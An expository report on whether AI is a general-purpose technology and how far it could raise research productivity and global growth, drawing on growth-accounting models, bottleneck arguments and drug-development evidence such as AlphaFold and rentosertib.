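# AI as a general-purpose technology: effects on other technologies and the conditions for very high global growth

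## General-purpose technologies and the arithmetic of growth

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Some economists and investors now include artificial intelligence (AI), and claim that it will raise economic growth both by saving labour and by speeding up progress in other broad technologies, such as robotics, energy storage and biotechnology. The economic historian Crafts (2021) makes a more cautious case in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*. He argues that the first Industrial Revolution mattered less for any quick rise in productivity than for a new method of invention, which raised technical progress in the long run. AI could do something similar if it makes research and development more productive.

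World output, the sum of all countries' gross domestic product adjusted for inflation, has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. Projections of the effect of AI run from an extra fraction of a percentage point a year to total growth of 30 percent. Very high growth, in what follows, means 7 percent a year or more, a range that takes in the 7.3 percent that the asset manager ARK Invest projects. Small differences in the annual rate compound into large ones:

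| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 2.1 |
| 7 percent | 10 | 5.4 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 33 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | about 700 |

### Does AI qualify as a general-purpose technology?

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept of a general-purpose technology in 1995, and economists have since drawn three criteria from their work. Many industries must use the technology, it must be capable of continuing technical improvement, and it must enable innovation in the industries that use it. The argument that such technologies raise growth depends mainly on the third criterion. An ordinary invention gives a one-time increase in what an economy can produce, while a general-purpose technology can lead to repeated increases. Firms in other industries invent new uses for it, those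 uses lead its producers to improve it, and the improvements make more uses possible.

Most tests of the criteria rely on patent citations, which take about a decade to accumulate. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, turned to job advertisements, reasoning that firms hire people for a technology before they obtain patents on it. They took some 202 million American postings from 2010 to October 2019 and ranked 21 emerging technologies on four measures:

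- how evenly the postings that ask for the technology spread across industries
- how many research jobs ask for it
- what fraction of its postings are research jobs
- how evenly those research jobs spread across industries.

Machine learning and related skills, such as data mining and natural language processing, ranked at or near the top throughout. Three of the four measures correlated with patent data in the expected direction, but the research fraction correlated in the opposite direction. The job measures also helped to predict the patent measures five years ahead. However, these results only rank technologies, and there is no agreed threshold above which a technology counts as general-purpose. A laboratory may also advertise for machine-learning skills because it wants to use the tool, as it would a microscope, without improving it.

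Those data end before the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) apply the same three criteria to generative AI in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. The surveys they collect differ widely on breadth of use. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, against 88 percent in a McKinsey survey of November 2025. The Census sample represents all American firms, most of them small, whereas McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

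The evidence for continuing improvement is stronger. A graphics processor that cost $349 in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion operations a second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, so the price of a unit of computation fell by about 98 percent. Better algorithms lowered the cost of training further.

Evidence that AI prompts inventions elsewhere is harder to interpret. The US Patent and Trademark Office began granting more AI-related patents in 2018, and the number has stayed about 50 percent higher since 2019. Baily and colleagues link the rise to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which was published in 2017. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Patents take an average of three years from application to grant, according to Goldfarb and colleagues, so a typical patent granted in 2018 was filed before the transformer existed.

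Records of actual use are more direct evidence. Anthropic, which develops Claude, matched millions of conversations with Claude to occupational tasks, and Baily and colleagues compared each occupation's share of that use with its share of American employment. Programmers and other computer and mathematical workers had a share of use far above their share of employment, and scientists were nearly as far above theirs. Occupations that make up 87.6 percent of employment had a share of use no higher than their share of employment. This pattern fits a technology that helps research better than it fits one that every sector already uses. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter also mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls, but that number is small and counts mentions rather than use.

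Baily and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) likewise conclude in an OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria. AI clearly keeps improving, and its use is broad but still shallow. It remains unclear whether AI leads to enough invention in other fields to change growth, because patents, job postings and usage logs measure activity but not how much it adds to output.

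### Total factor productivity

To measure what a technology has added to output, economists use growth accounting. It starts from a production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and gives the percentage rise in output from one percent more capital. In competitive markets it also equals the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. A is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of capital and labour. In growth rates the equation becomes a sum:

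growth of Y = α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L + growth of A

Statisticians can estimate every term except the last, which they calculate by subtraction. The last term therefore includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the other terms.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) breaks down British growth between 1831 and 1873, when output rose by 2.4 percent a year. With α at 0.4, added capital accounts for 0.9 points of that, added labour for 0.75, and growth in total factor productivity for the remaining 0.75.

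A new technology can add to this sum in three ways. Firms install more of the new equipment, which counts as capital. Equipment makers become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity in their industry. And users may reorganise their work around the equipment and gain more than they paid for, which economists call a spillover.

### What steam, electricity and computing added

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, presented figures for steam, electricity and computing in this format, each for the country that led in that technology. The table uses his electricity and computing figures from that paper and his fuller steam estimates from the 2003 paper. The steam figures refer to growth in output per worker, and the others to growth in output.

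| Technology | Period | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about 80 years after James Watt's engine. Even in 1830, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock, too small a share to raise overall growth much.

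The comparison has several limitations. The computing figures use quality-adjusted price indices, which do not exist for steam or electricity. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution, and without it, its contribution before 1995 would be close to electricity's. Only the electricity rows include spillovers. All the figures are gross, meaning that they do not subtract the growth that would have come from investing the money spent on power stations or computers in other machines. The series ends in 2000, so it omits the internet economy of the past quarter century.

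Even so, raising world growth from 3 to 7 percent would take four extra points a year, more than twice what computing added in its best five years in the country where it added most. Baily and colleagues point out that earlier digital technologies, including machine learning, are already part of recent growth, and that their effect may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace their contribution before it raised growth at all.

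Much of these technologies' contribution to growth came through other technologies that they made possible. Railways at first depended entirely on the steam engine, and between 1850 and 1870 they supplied 0.26 of steam's 0.38 points. Electricity contributed most in the 1920s, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their factories accordingly. Spillovers from that change account for about 0.7 of the decade's 0.98 points.

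Computing and genome sequencing are a more recent pair, and a closer parallel to the claim about AI, because the gain was in research. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software finds where the fragments overlap and puts them in order. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too many for anyone to assemble by hand. But sequencing became cheap only when engineers also developed the chemistry and optics to read millions of fragments at once.

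### Level effects, growth effects and the production of ideas

Suppose a new tool raises output by 10 percent and takes ten years to spread. Growth is then just under one point higher for ten years and afterwards returns to its old rate. Output stays 10 percent higher for good. This is a level effect, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Inventions that make research more productive are the usual candidates for one, and whether they deliver it depends on how research effort turns into technical progress. Economists describe that relation with an idea production function:

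dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, as before, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. R is research effort, whether scientists, equipment or AI systems supply it. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Below 1, the pace less than doubles because some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder improvement becomes as technology advances. At β = 0, constant research effort yields constant percentage growth. When β is positive, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year.

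Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which one percent more research effort raises the long-run level of technology.

With illustrative values of λ = 0.75 and β = 1.5, r is 0.5, so technology grows by 2 percent a year when research effort grows by 4 percent. If AI doubles research effort overnight and effort then keeps growing at 4 percent, technical progress jumps to about 3.4 percent a year, slows to about 2.5 percent after 25 years and drifts back towards 2. Technology ends up 41 percent above its original path. A one-time doubling of research effort is therefore also a level effect, but it unfolds so slowly that people living through it could easily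 mistake it for a permanent change in growth. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep research effort growing faster than 4 percent a year.

### Elasticity of substitution

The effect of cheap machines on output also depends on how well they can substitute for whatever remains scarce. Consider a café with one barista that buys more coffee machines. If every cup needs the barista, the second machine helps a little and the tenth does nothing. If customers can work the machines themselves, each new machine adds sales. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace the barista, is low in the first case and high in the second.

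Increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between them is at least 1. Suppose output depends on two inputs with equal weight, and one of them increases a hundredfold while the other stays fixed. In the standard formula, output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2 and tenfold with an elasticity of 1, the value that the production function above assumes for capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more of the plentiful input can never raise it beyond double. Economists who expect modest effects from AI and those who expect enormous ones often disagree more about this elasticity than about what AI systems can do.

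### Two meanings of "explosive"

"Explosive growth" sometimes means very fast growth at a constant rate, usually about 30 percent a year, which is ten times the recent global rate. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years but never becomes infinite.

Other papers use "explosive", or "singularity", for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. No real economy can do this, so a model with that result leaves out whatever limit would stop the process. It can still describe an acceleration before that limit takes hold. An economy could grow hyperbolically for decades without coming near 30 percent a year, or reach 30 percent and stay there.

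Suppose AI systems do all the research and research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology. The idea production function then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises without limit if the returns to research, r, are above 1, holds steady if r equals 1 and declines if r is below 1. With the r of 0.5 in the example above, progress would slow down even with all research automated.

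## How AI can raise the output of research in other fields

The idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity, but in practice AI can add to it in several ways. It can do tasks that researchers now do, such as writing code, reading the literature or analysing data. It can predict which molecules, materials or designs are likely to work, so that laboratories test fewer bad ones. It can also connect ideas from fields so far apart that no single researcher knows both. These gains have different limits, and most disagreement about AI in research is about those limits.

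*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) describes AI as the "invention of a method of invention". The phrase comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. Double-cross hybridisation gave breeders a way to produce many new varieties, each suited to a particular locality, and it raised farm output far more than any single variety did. Optical lenses, similarly, were useful in spectacles but also opened new fields of science when used in microscopes and telescopes.

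Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large datasets, may be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. Some methods of invention are useful in only a few fields. Genetically engineered laboratory mice, for example, changed biomedical research but have no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues sorted AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, rule-based systems and learning systems, and found that papers on learning shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. This is evidence that researchers tried the method in more fields, but not that those fields advanced faster. The paper also warns that companies may not share the large datasets that deep learning needs, which would slow everyone else's research.

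### Research tasks and the stage formula

Suppose a research project takes one year, and AI makes some stages of it faster. Let p be the share of the year that those stages take up, and k the number of times faster they become. The other stages still take 1−p of a year, and the faster ones now take p/k. The project therefore takes (1−p) + p/k years, and its speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1−p) + p/k)

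Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The table gives some values.

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

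If AI speeds up only the tasks that take half of a research project's time, it can at most double the project's speed, even if it finishes those tasks instantly. In drug development, for example, clinical trials take years however quickly a company finds the molecule.

The formula applies to the duration of a single project whose stages follow one another. A laboratory's yearly output can rise by more than the formula implies, because scientists waiting for a long experiment can start a second project, and money that AI saves at one stage can pay for more equipment or staff at another.

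### Bottlenecks under a fixed research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this shifting of money. A research team divides a fixed budget among many tasks. Machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. Progress depends on the output of all the tasks. In Jones's main examples, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so high output on one task makes up poorly for low output on another.

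Wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often uses one-third as the share of machines and other non-labour inputs. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The stage formula gives only 1.5 for the same third. The first figure is higher because the team moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, making them 1.5 times as fast, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

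AI can't replace everything in the non-labour third of research spending, because much of it goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI performs half of the non-labour tasks, infinitely productive AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over work that people do now. Suppose again that the machines are infinitely productive, so that only the remaining human tasks limit the team's speed. Human tasks accounted for two-thirds of spending at the start. If AI takes over half of them, the rest represent a third of the original spending, and the maximum speed-up is 1/(1/3)², or 9. Other automation shares give the following limits.

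| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. On these assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of researchers' current tasks to achieve this, however well it did them. If it took over 80 percent, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Millions of such AI systems would not make progress ten times as fast if more than half of human research tasks needed a laboratory, a patient or a telescope.

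The reliability of these numbers depends on the elasticity. Jones takes it from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they found values below 1 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they covered, and about 0.5 in the median field. But they estimated it from differences among the people on research teams, and Jones assumes that AI systems combine with people in the same way. As further support, he notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

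The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed. A new method of invention might make some tasks unnecessary, in which case Jones's limits would be too low. New tools can also create work for people, as the economist Bronwyn Hall points out in her discussion of Jones's paper. Computing transformed data analysis in particle physics, but physicists still do a large share of the important tasks.

The limits will differ by field. In pure mathematics and software, thinking makes up nearly all of the work, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In particle physics and drug development, experiments make up much more of the work. Jones proposes measuring the automation share in each field with detailed tests. One existing test, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separate tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 study could do 21 percent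 of them, but that figure is now out of date.

### Predicting which candidates to test

AI can also save testing time without running any tests, because better predictions reduce the number of tests a project needs. Suppose design takes 20 percent of a project's time and testing takes 80 percent. If AI makes design instantaneous, the project runs 1.25 times as fast. If AI instead halves the number of tests, the project runs 1.67 times as fast.

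*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models research as a search through combinations. If a design can include or leave out each of 30 components, more than a billion designs are possible. A predictive model gives each design a probability of success, and the researcher ranks the designs and tests them from the top. The researcher stops at the first success, or when the next design's expected value is less than the cost of testing it.

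Better prediction can make research worth doing when it otherwise wouldn't be. A hypothetical company has 1,000 candidate molecules, each test costs $1 million, and a success would earn $100 million, so a candidate is worth testing only if it has at least a 1 percent chance of success. Existing theory gives every candidate a 0.5 percent chance, so the company tests none. An AI model then identifies ten candidates with a 20 percent chance each and puts the rest at about 0.3 percent. The company now tests the ten one at a time until it finds a success. It has an 89 percent chance of finding one and needs between four and five tests on average. The expected number of molecules that work is still about five in the thousand, but the company can now tell which candidates are more likely to be among them.

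According to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prediction of this kind works best when a problem has too many possible combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, meets all three conditions. Many research problems don't, particularly those in which the researcher has yet to work out what to measure.

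A laboratory with a long list of good candidates also needs the capacity to test them. Agrawal and colleagues warn that without investment in testing, the gains from better prediction may never appear. Testing many candidates at once saves time but wastes tests, because the laboratory can't stop at the first success. Testing one at a time avoids this waste and becomes attractive when each test is fast. This is one reason governments are interested in "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result improves the next proposal. Canada awarded one of its largest federal research grants to such a project in April 2023. Cockburn and colleagues expected robotics to do little for research itself, which would prove wrong if these laboratories succeed.

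Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) extend their model to the whole research process in a later chapter, *AI in Science*. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. They multiply the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one doubles the output of research. This is more optimistic than Jones's model, in which the other tasks limit the gains from improving any one.

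It is reasonable to multiply the gains from better prediction and faster testing, because the number of discoveries a year equals the number of tests a year times the share that succeed. But that share can't exceed 100 percent, so if one test in ten succeeds today, perfect prediction would bring at most ten times as many discoveries. Further gains would require more or faster tests.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain necessary at some stages for about the next ten years. They base this partly on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. By January 2026 the best AI systems had reached 54 percent on the second version, compared with 60 percent for individual people, and they expected a gap to remain across the wide range of things that people judge well. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026, every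 leading model initially scored below 1 percent, but in September the foundation reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Puzzles are only a rough guide to scientific judgement, but such rapid progress makes the assumption look less safe over ten years.

### Connecting distant ideas

Many economists regard new ideas as combinations of old ones. Thomas Edison's electric lighting network, for example, combined his light bulb with the distribution system that gas companies already used. Martin Weitzman modeled this view formally in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), where he compared researchers to plant breeders who cross existing varieties.

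The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Weitzman concluded that an economy would eventually have more promising combinations than it had the resources to develop, so growth would depend on the resources available to process them. AI could increase those resources, because it can screen combinations cheaply and is trained on material from many more fields than any one person can learn.

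Whether this raises growth permanently depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues note that models in which researchers combine existing ideas can easily produce growth that accelerates without limit. They rule this out by assuming that the number of combinations researchers can search grows only in proportion to the number of existing ideas. They offer no measurement to support this assumption.

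*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) examines whether firms would want to use AI to combine distant ideas. In its model, each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. A more distant combination is less likely to succeed, but success brings a larger advance and a larger profit. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until another firm's innovation replaces its own. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, and by a larger proportion for more distant combinations.

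AI may not make firms more ambitious, because it also helps their rivals. Innovations arrive more often and each monopoly lasts less time, which makes large, risky projects less rewarding. Under some conditions, firms choose more distant combinations as AI takes over the first research tasks, then nearer ones once AI does a large share. Knowledge may still grow faster overall because small advances come more often, but growth slows if the typical advance shrinks fast enough.

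This reversal happens only because, in the model, a distant combination opens up more opportunities for other researchers, who then replace the original innovator sooner. When Bazzichi and colleagues remove this effect, more automation always leads firms to choose distances at least as great as before. The economist Joshua Gans, whose models they review, finds instead that moderately capable AI favours small advances in well-understood areas, and that only very capable AI encourages researchers to move further away. All of these results are theoretical, and the numbers in the simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues are illustrative, but the results show that better research tools need not lead to more radical research.

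### Harder ideas and the growth rate

AI would add to research effort at a time when each unit of effort has been producing less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them, adjusted for researchers' wages. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and its productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

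This definition of research productivity is demanding, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. Productivity counts as constant only if the same number of researchers can produce the same *percentage* improvement every year. As chips improve, the same percentage represents a larger absolute gain, so each chip researcher may be adding more transistors than before even though productivity, on this definition, is falling. The percentage is still the right measure for questions about economic growth.

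Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies returns to research, r, of about 0.32. Ten times the research effort would then eventually raise total factor productivity by a factor of 10^0.32, or about 2.1. The effect on annual growth depends on how long this takes:

| Years for productivity to rise 2.1-fold | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 1.5 points |
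| 100 | 0.7 points |

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how quickly the gains would arrive. Suppose that research effort rises tenfold overnight and otherwise grows by 4 percent a year, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Productivity is then 55 percent above its old path after ten years, 84 percent after 25 and about 100 percent after 50. This adds about 4.5 points a year to growth in the first decade, more than the four points needed to raise world growth from 3 to 7 percent, but only about 1.1 points a year over the next 15 years. A real expansion would be slower, since developers would need time to build the AI systems and laboratories to equip themselves for so much more work.

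The same value of r converts Benjamin Jones's short-run figures into long-run ones. If AI at first makes progress 1.44 times as fast, productivity eventually settles about 12 percent above its old path, or about 30 percent above it if progress is at first 2.25 times as fast. For the same reason, Jones expects the initial effect on growth to be larger than the lasting one.

These calculations all use an average r for a whole economy over many decades, but returns to research vary enormously between technologies. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chip density, for example, implies an r of about 5. If AI shifted research towards fields with high returns, the economy would grow faster than the average suggests, at least until slow progress in the other fields held it back.

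### Evidence from scientific fields

The models do not show how much AI has already changed research. The broadest evidence comes from publication records. Hao and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Bazzichi and colleagues, examined scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63 percent. This narrowing fits the worry that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data.

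The threefold difference does not show that AI tripled scientists' output. Scientists with more funding, larger teams or better computing skills are probably more likely to adopt AI, and they might have published more anyway. AI also makes papers quicker to write, so the number of papers may grow faster than knowledge.

Hill and Stein (2026) have a better basis for a causal claim. When DeepMind released AlphaFold2, researchers gained predicted structures for proteins whose structures nobody had determined. The release added much less for proteins whose structures were already known from experiments. Hill and Stein compared the two groups and found that basic research increased on the proteins that had lacked structures. The comparison is convincing if research on both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. In this case AI shifted research towards neglected subjects, the opposite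 of the narrowing in the publication data. But developing a new treatment takes much more than an increase in basic research on a protein.

Studies of companies come closer to measuring economic output. Acharya, Shao and Xu find that firms that adopt AI spend more on research and development, but not on buildings and equipment, and have higher productivity and market value. They calculate that adopters raise total factor productivity across the economy by about 1.5 percent in a typical year after adoption. As with scientists, firms that already have good prospects may be more likely to adopt AI. The economy-wide figure also depends on scaling up results from individual firms.

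Tests of AI agents measure what AI can do rather than what it has changed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two unpublished research questions from machine learning, where almost all the work is done on a computer. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they suggest that in mid-2026 the engineering was easier to automate than the judgement about what counts as a sound result. In the stage formula, that judgement would be part of the slow share, 1−p.

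The most reliable way to find out whether AI raises research output would be to give it to randomly chosen laboratories and compare them with the rest. Introducing it in stages can work nearly as well if the order is unrelated to the laboratories' prospects. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of one apparent study of this kind, a working paper by an MIT doctoral student. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) had reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials after receiving an AI tool in random order. Economists and journalists cited the result widely, and articles from before MIT's announcement may still rely on it.

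## Biotechnology: which steps AI shortens and which it does not

Drug development is a good test of how much AI can speed up research that depends on experiments, because companies and regulators record how long each stage takes and how many candidates fail. Biotechnology also includes crops and industrial enzymes, but the evidence on medicines is much better.

### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes how it behaves, then adjust the molecule until it seems safe and potent enough to try in people. This typically takes four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

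Human trials then take longer than everything before them. Another review, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, out of 10 to 15 years in total. Most candidates fail. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* puts the success rate at 52 percent in phase I and 28.9 percent in phase II, and the overall rate from the start of phase I to approval at 8.1 percent. These figures imply that about 54 percent of the drugs that pass phase II are approved.

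| Stage | Main question | Share that succeed | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | Which target, and which molecule? | Varies widely | Choosing targets, predicting protein structures, designing molecules |
| Phase I | Is the drug safe in a small group? | 52 percent | Designing molecules with fewer side effects |
| Phase II | Does it help patients? | 29 percent | Choosing better targets and suitable patients |
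| Phase III and approval | Does the benefit hold in a large group? | About 54 percent | Recruiting patients, analysing data, preparing applications |

Estimates of the average cost of a new drug range from $879 million, based on data from 2000 to 2018, to $2.6 billion. Trials account for much of the cost. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $670.8 million and 10.8 years for the three trial phases, including the cost of failures and of capital. Fewer than 5 percent of cancer drugs get through all three phases.

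### Faster discovery

A protein's shape determines which molecules can bind to it, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts these shapes, in 2021. Its clearest measured effect is that basic research increased on proteins that had no known structure, as Hill and Stein found. Any effect on approved medicines will take much longer to appear, because drug projects that began with the 2021 release would, at the usual pace, reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

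Newer systems also design the molecules. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from 90 percent for some targets to zero for others. Most were standard targets that researchers had already studied extensively. Researchers still have to test whether a protein that binds to its target is safe and useful in patients.

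The best-documented case of faster discovery is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from finding the target to selecting a candidate drug in about 18 months, less than half the usual time.

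This is one successful project, which its own developer reported. Broader claims also need some care. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Biotech Drug Discovery and Product Development*, for example, credits AI with cutting the time before trials by 75 percent, from three to five years down to 14 to 18 months, but those ranges allow for any reduction between 50 and 77 percent.

The stage formula gives the effect of faster discovery on the whole process. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them before trials, and AI makes the pre-trial work ten times as fast. Those four years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 6.4 years, so the project runs about 1.6 times as fast.

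Rentosertib's trials have taken about as long as usual. The drug entered phase I in 2021, and in September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in phase III. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take another three to four years under favourable conditions. Rentosertib would then reach the market eight or nine years after its first human trial, close to the industry median.

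### Success rates in human trials

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises work by Jayatunga and colleagues, the source of the most widely cited figures on AI-originated drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Twenty-one of the 24 compounds with phase I results succeeded in that phase, or about 87 percent, as did four of the ten with phase II results in theirs.

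Luck alone probably doesn't explain the phase I result. Estimates of the industry's usual phase I success rate range from 40 to 65 percent, and even at 65 percent, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about once in 75 attempts. But the AI companies may have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. The sample also includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use, and many such drugs have already passed safety tests.

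Ten drugs are too few to show any advantage in phase II. Some sources put the industry's usual success rate at about 40 percent, the same as for the AI drugs. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a current rate of 29 percent, from the data company PitchBook. If each AI drug had a 29 percent chance of success, four or more out of ten would succeed about one time in three.

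*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the two phases. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how the body processes it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI has become good at designing molecules that people tolerate and the body processes well, but it doesn't yet reliably predict which targets matter in human disease.

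By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs is a vendor with an interest in the technology, so it has little reason to understate the record. Some AI projects have ended early. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, stopped work on the drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

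The first approval of an AI drug could come soon, depending on what counts as one. IntuitionLabs includes zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, among its AI-associated candidates. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14 percent of those who took Sotyktu, an existing drug. Both drugs act on the same protein, so approval would be evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target.

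Rentosertib is a harder test because AI also chose its target. Its phase 2a trial, reported in 2025, enrolled 71 adults in China with the disease. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe, and it met that standard, with rare side effects that included liver problems.

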